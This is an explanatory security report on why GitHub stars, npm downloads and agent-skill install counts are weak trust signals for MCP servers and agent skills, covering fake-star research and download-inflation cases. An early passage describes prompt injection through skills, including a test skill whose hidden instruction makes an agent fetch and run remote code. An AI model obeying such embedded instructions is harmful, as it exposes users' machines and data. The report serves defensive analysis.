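# Stars, download counts and install rankings as trust signals for AI agent tools

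## What stars, downloads and install counts measure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by running commands, reading files and calling other software. Agent tools are software or instructions that an agent can load to gain an ability. Most are either MCP servers or agent skills. An MCP server is a program that offers agents functions, such as sending email or controlling a web browser, through a common interface standard called the Model Context Protocol. An agent skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which has instructions for a task, and sometimes scripts as well.

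Users find AI agent tools in registries, which are public catalogs that list tools, make them searchable and often rank them. According to Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server*, a user without a registry would have to find, evaluate and configure each MCP server by hand. Registries take over the finding and much of the configuring, but users still have to evaluate the tools. To help with that, most listings show GitHub stars, downloads, installs or a rank that depends on them. These are popularity signals because they measure attention or use. They become trust signals when people treat them as evidence that a tool is safe or well made. How well they support that conclusion depends partly on what makes each number go up.

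Choosing the wrong tool can do harm because a tool works with whatever access the agent has. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes malicious skills as either running code of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine or instructing the agent to send sensitive data to a remote server. The second kind of attack needs only plain text. In *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, the web company Vercel calls skills "prompt injections by design", meaning that a skill is text written to steer a language model. Vercel's staff wrote a test skill with a hidden instruction to run a helper script, which then fetched and ran code from elsewhere. Attackers have done much the same. One malicious skill in a comparison of scanners on ramimac.me posed as a command-line wallet for the cryptocurrency Solana and ran commands from an attacker's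 server on the victim's machine.

### Stars

Most of these tools have their source code on GitHub, with each project in its own repository. Anyone with an account can star a public repository once by clicking a button, without having installed the software or read its code. People star projects to bookmark them, to thank the author, or because a post about the project was circulating that day. The total doesn't show how many people had each reason.

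A star also applies to a whole repository, so when a repository holds several tools, its star count doesn't show how many people care about each one. In November 2026 GitHub listed two Microsoft servers, one for Azure and one for Fabric, with 3,854 stars each, apparently because they share a repository. mcp.directory's *MCP Server Leaderboard* lists three reference servers (for step-by-step reasoning, memory and file access) with 80,527 stars each and ranks them third, fourth and fifth.

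An older project's star count can include stars it received before it supported MCP. The directory MCPFind treats star counts as a sign of community trust, but acknowledges that most top servers had existed in some form for over a year, even where MCP support was recent. Netdata, a monitoring program that long predates the protocol, ranked second in GitHub's list with 81,418 stars. Most people who starred it were presumably interested in the monitoring program rather than its MCP support.

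### npm downloads

Many MCP servers reach users through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Its download count rises by one each time npm's servers successfully deliver a package file, whether or not the downloader has logged in. npm's *numeric precision matters*, an old post on a blog the company has since closed, calls this definition "naïve by design". The total includes downloads by automated build servers, mirrors that copy the whole registry, and robots that download every package to analyze it, so it is much larger than the number of people who typed an install command.

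Download counts also miss some installs. A developer who reinstalls a package usually gets it from a cache on the same machine, so npm doesn't count the install. Build servers often keep caches too, unless each build starts on a fresh disposable machine. Mirrors download each version only once, usually on the day it comes out, which implies that every new release adds another batch of mirror downloads. npm decided against filtering out bots, partly because filtering is hard and never fully accurate, and partly because build tool developers want automated use to count. It advised treating the numbers as "directional indicators" of popularity, not as a number of users.

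### Installs on skills.sh

skills.sh is Vercel's public leaderboard of agent skills. It does not host skills or take submissions. Anyone can put a skill in a GitHub repository, and the skill appears on the leaderboard once people install it with Vercel's command-line tool. Vercel had tracked more than 45,000 skills this way by the time of its post on the leaderboard. The ranking, according to skills.sh's *Documentation*, rests on anonymous telemetry, that is, on usage reports the tool sends home.

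When a user installs a skill, the Skills CLI sends an ordinary web request whose URL lists the source repository, the skills, the agents that will use them, and the CLI version. The request doesn't include a login or the skill's version. The CLI doesn't send the request when it detects that it is running on an automated build system, so skills.sh avoids some of the automated traffic that inflates npm's figures, but it relies on the user's copy of the CLI to detect this.

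To avoid counting one installation many times, skills.sh keeps a short fingerprint, which its *Privacy* page describes as a hash derived from the IP address and a summary of how the program opened its encrypted connection. The site removes duplicates hourly and then discards the fingerprint, so on that description the same machine could count again an hour later. Users can turn telemetry off, which excludes their installs from the totals. The site's about page says users opt in, but its privacy page explains how to opt out. The command-line tool reports removals as well as installs, but the public totals come from install events.

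### Downloads and installs on ClawHub

ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, counts at most one download of a skill per identity per day, in universal time. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, the identity is the user's account if the request carries a valid token and the IP address otherwise. Twenty colleagues who fetch a skill on the same day from one office IP address without logging in add one download in total, while a script that fetches it every day for a year adds 365.

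Install counts are narrower than download counts because they include only users who have logged in to the command-line tool, completed an installation and left telemetry on. Each user counts once per skill. In January 2026, orlyjamie (2026), a contributor proposing a fix to the download counter, recommended that ClawHub play down downloads because anyone can download anonymously, whereas stars and installs require a logged-in session. Downloads can far exceed installs. tjefferson's *Clawhub Skills Stats*, a skill for looking up the statistics of other skills, appeared on ClawHub with 396 downloads and one install. Some of the other 395 downloads may have come from people who were not logged in or who fetched the archive through a browser, and some may have come from crawlers, but the counts don't distinguish between them. OpenClaw's interface treats a request to sort skills by installs as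 a request to sort by downloads.

Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, "current installs" counts everyone who has reported an install and has not deleted their telemetry, even if they have since uninstalled the skill. As late as May 2026, OpenClaw documented a rule closer to the label's plain meaning, which dropped users from the count if they removed the skill from every folder or went 120 days without a report.

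| Number | What raises it | Who can raise it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub star | A click on a repository | Any GitHub account, once | Whether the person used or read the code; which tool in a shared repository |
| npm download | npm delivers one package file | Anyone, including mirrors, build servers and scanners | The number of people; installs from a local cache |
| skills.sh install | The install command sends a report | Anyone, without a login | Users with telemetry off; removals; the skill's version |
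| ClawHub download | One account or IP address fetches a skill on a given day | Anyone, without a login | Whether the same person came back; whether the skill ever ran |
| ClawHub install | A user's first reported install | Any logged-in user | Everyone not logged in; later uninstalls |

### What the MCP catalogs display

The official MCP Registry does not measure or rank the popularity of servers. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened it in preview on September 8, 2025, as a store of descriptions that point to packages hosted on npm and elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol documentation calls this metadata "deliberately unopinionated", and the charter of the project's registry working group puts ranking servers on users' behalf outside its scope. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name, but under Model Context Protocol's *moderation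 policy*, maintainers generally do not remove servers for being buggy or having security vulnerabilities. A listing is therefore not an endorsement. The project leaves such judgments to other catalogs, which copy its entries and may add user ratings, download counts and scan results, according to Model Context Protocol's guide for these catalogs.

GitHub launched its own registry of MCP servers on September 16, 2025, and sorted them by stars and community activity, which it advertised as "signal over noise" (GitHub, 2025). The registry held 44 servers when GitHub published *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. By November 2026 it held 790, and the front page listed them strictly by stars, starting with Microsoft's file converter at 195,386. The star count was the only number beside each name.

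Smithery counts something closer to use. Its text listing, *MCP Servers*, shows each server's number of "connections". Its API returns the same figure as "useCount", and its website uses the label "uses". None of these labels makes clear whether an agent that calls a server a thousand times adds one to the total or a thousand. In June 2026 the listing was not sorted by this count. Servers with a "verified" tag came before those without, and the server with the most connections on the page, a verified one for the betting market Polymarket with 74,994, was eighteenth.

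Glama combines several measures into a score. Glama's *20 Best GitHub MCP Servers, Compared (November 2026)* (2026) gives adoption (stars, package downloads and use through Glama itself) 40 percent of the basic weight and "trust" 9 percent. Trust here means that the server has a license and comes from the vendor whose product it connects to. The server in second place scored zero on trust and 84.4 overall. Glama does adjust for suspicious downloads, halving the credit for those that lack the weekday pattern of human traffic. In July 2025, PulseMCP, another large directory, showed estimated weekly downloads for its 4,877 servers, and its *MCP Server Directory* let users sort by popularity over the week, the month or all time.

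### From popular to safe

A user who concludes that a skill is safe because it has 50,000 installs is assuming that the installs came from real people, that those people inspected the skill or would have noticed any harm, and that the current version is the one they used.

The counters do little to ensure that they are counting real people, and npm openly says its counter doesn't. ClawHub's download figure counts addresses and days, and a skills.sh install is a web request that a person may not have made. Some people also inflate counts deliberately, and sellers offer GitHub stars in bulk.

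A skill can have 50,000 real users and still may not have been inspected by any of them. Skills are readable, and skills.sh urges users to review the SKILL.md file before installing, but anyone who relies on the install count instead raises it without checking the skill. Users will complain about a skill that wrecks their files, but one that does its job while also copying a password to a remote server leaves them satisfied, and they may even star it. When somebody does notice the harm, the counts barely change, because users can remove a star but can't undo a download, and uninstalling a skill doesn't lower its ClawHub install count.

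Stars and install counts can also reflect earlier versions of a tool. A repository keeps its stars however much its contents change. The skills.sh install report omits the skill's version, so all installs count toward one total under the skill's name. A careful user could detect a change because the site publishes a cryptographic hash of each skill's current files (described in skills.sh's *API Reference*), but the hash doesn't show how many installs came before the change. Vercel also merges the counts of a skill that has moved between repositories, which is sensible but lets the skill keep its old reputation at the new address. ClawHub's install reports include a version when the tool knows it, but the displayed total combines all versions. A publisher can therefore build up a count with a harmless skill and later replace it with a harmful one.

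None of this makes a count worthless. What matters is how much more often safe tools reach a given count than malicious ones do. In terms of odds:

odds of malice, given the count = prior odds of malice × P(count | malicious) / P(count | safe)

In an invented example, one tool in a hundred is malicious, and a fifth of safe tools reach 1,000 installs but only one malicious tool in a hundred does. Knowing that a tool has 1,000 installs then lowers the odds that it is malicious from 1-to-99 to 1-to-1,980, so the count is very helpful. But if malicious publishers fake enough installs for 80 percent of their tools to reach 1,000, the odds rise to 4-to-99. That is about a 4 percent chance of malice, compared with 1 percent for all tools, so 1,000 installs become a mild warning.

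### When a signal informs

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) sets out the general condition for a signal to separate high quality from low. In its model, employers can see an applicant's schooling but not their productivity, and schooling does not raise productivity. Schooling can still sort applicants if it costs the less productive ones more. In Spence's example, workers produce either 1 or 2, and a quantity y of schooling costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive stay away if 2 − y* < 1 and the more productive enroll if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so any y* between 1 and 2 separates them. If schooling cost both groups the same, no threshold would separate them. For a popularity signal, the relevant cost is the forging cost, which is what someone must spend to produce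 the signal without the quality behind it. An honest publisher gets installs by making something useful, while a dishonest one has to pay for them, so the count separates the two only if the forging cost exceeds what the dishonest publisher expects to gain. Where a counter rises by one for each anonymous web request, that cost is unlikely to be large.

A number can also meet Spence's condition for years and then stop meeting it because people start to act on it. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. Later that decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim: the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track.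 People have little reason to forge an install total that nobody looks at, but much more reason once it determines who appears at the top of a public page. On skills.sh, Vercel saw people trying to inflate their install counts within days of the launch.

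## Fake stars on GitHub

A GitHub star looks harder to forge than an anonymous download because each star needs its own account. Sellers get around this by controlling many accounts. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sellers found through Google in July 2024. The cheapest charged $0.10 a star, with a minimum order of 100 and delivery within a week. Two others charged $0.12, and one of them had a minimum order of 20 and promised instant delivery. The most expensive charged $1.62 and took 7 to 30 days.

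Sellers also offer stars through messaging apps and the Chinese shopping site Taobao, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Some developers trade stars instead of buying them, on exchange platforms such as GitStar or in chat groups whose members star one another's repositories. Other projects offer rewards for stars. The Chinese database project OceanBase offered gifts in 2021, and its chief technology officer apologized after a controversy. GitHub's acceptable use policies prohibit buying, trading and rewarding stars, under rules against inauthentic interactions, rank abuse and rewarded activity. The study by He and colleagues counts all three kinds of stars as fake. The people who wanted OceanBase's gifts were presumably real, so a fake star can come from a real user who had no interest in the project.

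Most of the evidence about who buys fake stars comes from blog posts and news reports. Startups buy them because investors look at star counts when judging an open-source product. Larger companies occasionally buy them too, and some developers buy them to improve a résumé. Attackers buy them to make a malicious repository look like a working project. One repository that He and colleagues reported to GitHub had 111 stars, and they suspect at least 109 were fake. Its README described a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency through a hidden call to a remote script.

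Their study built on three earlier investigations. In 2020, Kun Du and colleagues used decoys to identify 1,023 seller-controlled accounts. They trained classifiers on these accounts and found another 63,872 suspected ones from 2015 to 2019, but they did not measure which repositories received the stars. In 2023, the data software company Dagster published a rule for spotting throwaway accounts. In 2024, the security firm Check Point described the Stargazers Ghost Network, a malware campaign whose repositories had stars from thousands of highly suspicious accounts. The study by He and colleagues adapted Dagster's rule for one of its detectors and used the Ghost Network to test the result.

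### How StarScout finds suspected fake stars

Their program, StarScout, searches GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that lists the account, repository and time for each new star. These entries remain after GitHub deletes a repository or an account, so StarScout can detect campaigns that have disappeared from the site. It searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

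StarScout has a detector for each of two methods sellers can use to supply fake stars. A seller can register new accounts for each order and then abandon them, which leaves accounts with almost no history. A seller can also reuse the same accounts for many customers. Those accounts may have a convincing history, but because the seller has promised each customer delivery within days or weeks, they keep starring the same repositories at about the same time.

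The first detector flags accounts with a low-activity signature, meaning they have starred exactly one repository and done at most one other thing, in that repository on the same day. Some real people fit this description, such as someone who signs up, stars a friend's project and never returns. StarScout therefore ignores these stars unless a repository has at least 50 of them, a threshold that He and colleagues chose because sellers often set it as their minimum order.

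The second detector looks for a lockstep signature, meaning that the same group of accounts stars the same group of repositories within short time windows. The definition has four parameters: a minimum number of accounts n, a minimum number of repositories m, a fraction ρ and a window length Δt. A set of accounts U and a set of repositories R show a lockstep signature if:

- |U| ≥ n and |R| ≥ m
- for every repository r in R, there is a subset U_r of U with at least ρn accounts, and a start time t_r, such that every account in U_r starred r between t_r and t_r + Δt

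Each repository can have its own window and its own subset of the accounts. Suppose that n = 3, m = 3, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days. Since ρn is 1.5, each repository needs stars from at least two of the three accounts within 30 days. In this invented example, a dash means that the account never starred the repository:

| | Repository x | Repository y | Repository z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account a | March 1 | – | June 5 |
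| Account b | March 9 | April 2 | – |
| Account c | – | April 20 | June 30 |

The two stars for x are 8 days apart, those for y 18 days and those for z 25 days, so the group qualifies even though no account starred all three repositories. If account c had waited until July 20 to star z, the gap would have been 45 days and z would have dropped out. With only two repositories left, the group would no longer have qualified. Setting ρ to 1 would require every account to star every repository. A seller could avoid that test by sending a different selection of accounts to each customer.

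Three accounts could easily show this pattern by chance. StarScout uses n = 50, m = 10, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days, so a group must have at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and at least 25 of the accounts must have starred each repository within 30 days. The smallest qualifying group has 250 such stars, an average of five per account.

StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook deployed against fake likes, because checking every combination of accounts and repositories would take far too long. CopyCatch starts from a few seed repositories, adjusts the time window for each, and looks for the largest group of accounts and repositories that fits. It is not guaranteed to find every group. He et al. ran it on overlapping six-month blocks to avoid missing groups at the boundary between two blocks.

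The detectors flagged about 6.0 million stars in 26,254 repositories, 1.06 million of them for low activity and 4.93 million for lockstep behavior. But a repository can have fake stars without having bought any. Many very popular projects had relatively few fake stars, probably because sellers' accounts star well-known repositories to look normal.

StarScout therefore filters for campaigns. It keeps a repository only if, in at least one month, the repository gained more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up more than half of its new stars. Suspected fakes must also exceed 10 percent of its all-time stars. The filter left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts, or roughly 205 stars per repository. The 3.81 million figure is a better estimate of stars obtained to promote a repository than the six million in the paper's title, which includes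 probable camouflage.

### How reliable the detections are

He and colleagues chose not to buy stars as a test because the money would have gone to the sellers. To find out how many fake stars StarScout misses, they used a list of 847 repositories with more than 50 stars each and 15,672 suspicious accounts from the Stargazers Ghost Network. StarScout found 688 of the repositories (81 percent) and 11,903 of the accounts (76 percent).

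False alarms were harder to estimate because nobody outside the market can check whether a particular star was bought. The researchers instead counted how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub, reasoning that GitHub removes fraudulent ones. As of January 2025, 90.42 percent of repositories with campaigns were gone, compared with 5.03 percent of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57.07 percent and 3.54 percent.

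Before filtering, only 14.38 percent of the repositories flagged by the low-activity detector were gone, but the share rose to 79.36 percent after filtering. For the lockstep detector, it rose from 82.03 to 90.70 percent. Stars from many nearly empty accounts are therefore weak evidence of fake stars by themselves, and lockstep behavior is much stronger evidence.

The deletion rates limit how many ordinary repositories StarScout could have flagged by mistake. If ordinary repositories disappear at the baseline rate, about 95 percent of those mistakes should still be online. Only 1,783 of the 18,617 flagged repositories were, so at most about 1,900, or one in ten, can be mistakes. But the mistakes would be concentrated among the repositories still online, which are the only ones someone can choose from today, and the deletion rates can't show which of these bought stars. GitHub also removes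 malware whether or not its stars are fake, so a high deletion rate is more direct evidence that the repositories were bad than that their stars were bought.

StarScout can also miss fake stars. It would miss a purchase of 20 stars, which one of the seven sellers offered, and it could miss a gift campaign that attracted established users with little else in common. Sellers of fake likes on Facebook learned to imitate normal users and spread out their activity to avoid detectors that looked for bursts, and star sellers could do the same. He and colleagues say their evidence is not enough to justify punishing an individual account or repository. They point out that even if StarScout were 99 percent precise, it would wrongly accuse about 180 repositories. GitHub could check further because it has private data such as IP addresses.

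### How common the campaigns were

Fake star campaigns began to increase in 2022 and surged in 2024. At the peak in July 2024, 3,499 repositories had campaigns, or 16.66 percent of those that gained at least 50 stars that month. The share of accounts in campaigns peaked in March 2024 at 6.59 percent of those active on GitHub, or 117,024 accounts.

Even so, fake stars never made up more than about 1 percent of all stars in a month. The two findings are compatible because a typical campaign adds a few hundred stars, while the largest projects collect thousands. Buying 200 stars has little effect on the top of GitHub's overall ranking, but it can easily make an unknown repository look as if a modest community uses it.

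Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with fake star campaigns (0.42 percent) appeared on GitHub Trending, a page where developers commonly look for software that is currently attracting attention. This is probably an undercount, because the archive of trending pages that He et al. used covers only five programming languages. They conclude that GitHub's trending algorithm filters out most superficial popularity. That may be right, but many of the repositories may also have had too few stars to qualify.

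Registries such as npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python, held 738 packages that linked to 229 of the repositories (1.23 percent). This is an undercount because publishers don't have to link a package to its source code. The median package had 380 stars. About 70 percent of the packages had no dependent packages in their registry, and 77.5 percent had no dependent repositories on GitHub. Some of the packages did reach real users. Socket, a security company whose staff worked on the study, added the detector to its product and raised alerts for 283 of about two million customer software inventories.

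### What they promoted

About 84 percent of the repositories were active for fewer than ten days. GH Archive doesn't store the contents of repositories, so He and colleagues could study only the names of the deleted ones. "Bot" appeared 1,071 times, "free" 856 times and "crack" 721 times, and "hack", "cheat" and "roblox" were also common. They infer from surviving repositories with similar names that most of the deleted ones were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

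The campaign accounts often lasted longer than the repositories. Those that the lockstep detector caught were active for about as long as ordinary accounts that star repositories. Most campaign accounts (78 percent) did almost nothing except star repositories. Another 15 percent also created repositories and uploaded code, and the researchers could not always tell whether these accounts belonged to real people. The remaining 7 percent divided their activity between starring and forking (copying) repositories, and may have belonged to sellers who offered both. A high fork count therefore doesn't prove that a repository's stars are real.

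The researchers sorted three groups of the 1,783 surviving repositories by subject: all 78 that had reached Trending, all 229 with linked packages, and a random 299 of the rest.

| Subject | Random sample of the rest | Reached Trending | Linked to packages | All three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or phishing | 31.1% | 20.5% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| AI and language models | 15.1% | 32.1% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
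| Blockchain | 10.0% | 12.8% | 19.2% | 13.1% |
| Tools and applications | 13.0% | 19.2% | 9.6% | 12.6% |
| Tutorials and demos | 20.4% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 12.1% |

Across the three groups combined, AI projects were the largest category after spam and phishing, but the combined figures overrepresent repositories that reached Trending or had packages. In the random sample, tutorials and demos outnumbered AI projects, though some of them were also about AI, because lists of language model tools counted as tutorials. Among the repositories that reached Trending, AI was the largest category. Many of the AI repositories accompanied academic papers or were startup products, and their owners had reasons to want stars that were unrelated to malware.

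The researchers checked their sorting against OpenAI's o3-mini language model, and the two agreed fairly well (a Cohen's κ of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the model sometimes missed well-disguised phishing repositories whose READMEs looked legitimate. An AI agent that judges a tool from its description could make the same mistake.

An attacker can build up a repository's reputation before adding malware. One malicious repository that stayed online, temp1, initially looked like a machine learning project, and its owner added a link to malware six months after creating it. StarScout had flagged 197 of its stars, and 175 of them were still there a year later. In other cases, GitHub had removed nearly all of a malicious repository's stars but left the repository online. Hao He and colleagues suspect that GitHub handles fake accounts and malware separately, without using one to find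 the other. They reported 130 phishing repositories, all of which were gone by August 2025.

### Whether fake stars attract real ones

Startups that buy stars usually hope that a higher count will attract real users. He and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicts a repository's new real stars in one month from its real and fake stars in earlier months. "Real" here means that StarScout did not flag the star. Their preferred version controls for stable differences between repositories and for changes over time that affect all of them. It used 12,738 monthly observations:

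log real(t) = 0.364 log real(t−1) + 0.148 log real(t−2) + 0.097 log all_real(t−3)
+ 0.074 log fake(t−1) + 0.029 log fake(t−2) − 0.045 log all_fake(t−3)
+ repository effect + month effect

In this equation, real(t−1) is the number of real stars gained in the previous month, and all_real(t−3) is the total accumulated up to three months earlier. The fake terms are the same counts for fake stars. Because the variables are logarithms, each coefficient is approximately the percentage change in new real stars that goes with a 1 percent change in that variable.

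In this model, a repository that gained twice as many fake stars in one month would gain about 5 percent more real stars the next month and 2 percent more the month after. Doubling its real stars is associated with a 29 percent increase the next month. After two months, the association with fake stars turns negative, and doubling their accumulated total is associated with about 3 percent fewer new real stars. The researchers tested versions with one to six separate monthly lags, and every version with these controls showed the same early gain and later loss.

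They warn that this may not be cause and effect. An inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that would have lost people's interest anyway. Most of the repositories also had too short a history for a standard test of whether one series helps to predict another. The early gain is also uncertain, because StarScout missed about a quarter of the accounts in the Ghost Network, and the regression counts any bought star that StarScout misses as real. If a seller delivers an order over two months, some of the second month's fake stars could look like new genuine interest. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) avoids some of these problems with a randomized experiment.

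Hao He and colleagues advise startups not to buy stars, partly because the benefit is small and brief. The later loss deters an attacker much less when the repository will be online for only a week. The attacker needs only a few visitors to trust the star count and run the program before GitHub removes the repository.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The StarScout data end in December 2024. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) provide figures up to March 2026 for 15 open-source frameworks for building AI agents. Their test is simpler than StarScout's and flags a star if at least two of three conditions are met: the account was no more than seven days old, its profile was empty, and the repository received at least 50 stars in the same hour.

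Three frameworks had more than 5 percent of their stars flagged. Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, had 27.7 percent flagged (40,547 of 146,655). AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, had 16.8 percent, and OpenAI's Agents SDK had 5.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues call these stars anomalous but do not claim that anyone bought them.

AutoGPT's figure is easy to explain without fake stars. It gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, when demonstrations of it went viral, and about 61 percent of all its stars arrived during hours when it gained at least 50. The test automatically flagged any account with an empty profile that starred it during one of those hours. Langflow's stars are harder to explain, because few came in bursts and most of the flagged ones came from accounts created the day they starred it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that news of IBM's plan to acquire Langflow's parent company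 may have brought extra attention. A tool for people who write little code might also attract many newcomers to GitHub. StarScout's results show how often this kind of test can mislead, since its low-activity detector was weak until He and colleagues added the campaign filter. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because StarScout looked for different patterns.

Attackers continued to use fake stars in 2026. In June, *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on a campaign that promoted cryptocurrency-stealing malware with fake stars and AI-narrated YouTube videos. A much larger campaign followed in November. The security company JFrog found 1,559 repositories promoting supposed game cheats and similar tools, on 1,557 GitHub accounts registered in the middle of that month (*Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat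 Malware*, The Hacker News, 2026). During the latest wave, a new repository appeared about every half minute for 11 hours. The one malicious program JFrog recovered was built to steal browser passwords, cookies and gaming sessions. The number of victims is unknown.

The accounts had traded about 340,000 stars among themselves, or roughly 200 per repository. At the lowest price from 2024, these would have cost $34,000, but the attackers needed no seller because each account could star hundreds of the others' repositories. The main expense in forging stars is therefore getting the accounts. Someone who controls 1,500 accounts can give up to 1,500 stars to every repository they create, at almost no extra cost, until GitHub removes the accounts. This is one argument for weighting stars by the account's history, as He and colleagues recommend.

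Similar repositories have imitated AI software. On November 30, 2026, InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* identified nine that posed as Windows versions of tools and models such as Langflow, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. Nine new accounts had posted them within two hours. The repositories contained no real code and linked to outside pages with instructions to paste a command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, or open a locked ZIP file. JFrog found the same two methods in the lure it analyzed, so the same people may be behind both. InsiderLLM reports that bought stars are getting such repositories onto GitHub's popular lists. Its nine examples came from its own news monitor, which had flagged them as trending, so they don't show how often this happens across GitHub.

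Researchers outside GitHub would now struggle to repeat the StarScout study on recent data. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a study of abuse on GitHub, adopts StarScout to detect fake stars, but StarScout depends on GH Archive. According to ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub*, the archive has recorded almost nothing except code uploads since mid-2025, so it greatly undercounts newer stars.

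GitHub has also closed the other obvious source, the public lists of who starred each repository. In June 2026, it announced in *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026) that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to see its list, because spammers had been collecting users' details from the lists. The change also broke star-history.com, which charts how repositories gain stars. Its author, Tianzhou, writes in *The New GitHub Star History API* that GitHub had not realized people used the lists this way.

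In September, GitHub's *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* (2026) announced a replacement that gives daily and weekly star totals without naming accounts. Anyone can still use these totals to see that a repository gained 300 stars in one day. But the totals don't show which accounts starred which repositories, which is the information needed to detect a lockstep signature.

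## Inflated download counts for software packages

npm counts every package file it delivers as a download, so anyone can inflate a package's count by requesting its file. In *How I exploited NPM downloads... and why you shouldn't trust them*, the software developer Andy Richardson (2021) described using automated requests to download one package's file repeatedly. The package passed one million downloads within about a month, at no cost to him. It had no users, according to his notes on the project, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

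In the comments, Oscar Franco objected that the metric would still be useful unless a significant share of people were faking it. Robert Myers replied with the example of a package named "exxpress" with 30 million downloads, which a developer could easily mistake for the popular package they wanted. Myers's example is more relevant to safety, because an attacker has to inflate only one lookalike package to mislead the people who come across it, even if no other count is inflated. Richardson added that download counts are at best loosely related to the number of users.

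The method still worked five years later. In May 2026, the security company Tenable reported in *Download pumping* that an ordinary office laptop added 17,000 downloads to a test package in about an hour. Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, found no sign that npm limits repeat downloads, for example by counting each IP address once per day. That rule would have reduced the laptop's 17,000 downloads to one. Swierzy and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit wouldn't prevent faking, but it would take an attacker much more effort.

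### Millions of downloads for a malicious package

In April 2025, Paul McCarty of the security company Safety found express-exp, a new npm package that installed a program for stealing browser data from Windows computers. McCarty reported in *Russian hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages* that npm showed 451,019 downloads on the package's first day and 4,531,209 over the next week. The same npm account had published nine other packages with the same malware. The most downloaded of those had 142 downloads in a week, so the attackers had apparently inflated the count for only one of the ten.

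McCarty suspected that they had used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from many different people. He had not confirmed this, and Tenable's later test suggests that they may not have needed proxies. Downloads averaged about 18,800 an hour on the first day and about 27,000 an hour over the following week. Two laptops like Tenable's could have produced that many if npm allowed such traffic for a whole week.

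*Reputation Radar #12* (2026), a weekly digest from the security company Reput.io, says that JFrog spent six months tracking a more recent and much larger npm campaign that faked hundreds of millions of downloads. JFrog named it Equation of Compromise. One laptop working at the speed of Tenable's would need about eight months to fake 100 million downloads, so the attackers probably used several machines or a faster method.

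### Download pumping

Attackers can also raise a package's download count without sending download requests themselves, by publishing many versions for mirrors and security scanners to download automatically. Even a trivial change requires a new version, because npm stopped letting authors overwrite published ones in February 2014. A package with no users can thus gain downloads roughly in proportion to the number of versions published. Tenable calls the deliberate use of this effect "download pumping".

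To measure *a*, Tenable repeatedly published new versions of three test packages. The first package changed only its version number and averaged 135.55 downloads per version. The second had a script that ran on installation, a common way to launch malware, and averaged 141.91. The third had a script that changed with every version, and averaged 158.16. Tenable concludes that security scanners download a package more when it looks suspicious. That is plausible, but with only one package of each kind, the small gap between the first two could be chance. Even the first package would have reached 10,000 downloads after about 74 versions.

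Tenable first saw attackers use the technique in February 2026, with the malicious npm package ambar-src. Its name probably imitated ember-source, which has over 11 million downloads, according to Tenable's *New Malicious npm Package "ambar-src" Targets Developers with Open Source Malware* (2026). The attackers began by uploading 428 harmless versions in two hours, containing utility functions for numbers, text and dates. Three days later, when the package had more than 30,000 downloads, they published a version that gave them control of any computer that installed it. They uploaded 724 versions in all, and the package reached about 50,000 downloads.

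Both totals come to roughly 70 downloads per version, as one would expect if nearly all the traffic came from machines that fetch each version once. Tenable's own tests averaged about twice as many. Tenable doesn't explain the difference, but some scanners may skip versions published in such quick succession.

The number of people who installed the malware can't be determined from these figures, because a hundred real installs would have raised the average by only 0.14 downloads per version. In its first report, Tenable treated the 50,000 downloads as a sign of how fast such an attack can spread, but in May it attributed them to automated traffic. Two security practitioners quoted by the company ReversingLabs say that ambar-src had no real users, but the data don't establish that.

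The many versions also gave ambar-src a long release history, which made it look like an established, actively maintained project. Developers usually look at npm's weekly download count, which falls again once the mirrors have copied every version, but the release history remains. The release times would still have looked suspicious, since hundreds of versions were published only seconds apart.

Tenable recommends waiting three or four days before installing a new package or a new version. The ambar-src case shows why the wait should apply to versions too. The package was already three days old when its malicious version appeared, so a three-day wait based on the package's age would have ended at about that time. A three-day wait for each version would have worked, because npm removed the package less than five hours after the malicious version came out. However, John Strand of Black Hills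 Information Security told ReversingLabs that delaying updates often creates more risk than it prevents, because most updates are legitimate and users stay exposed to known vulnerabilities in the meantime.

### Fake packages on NuGet

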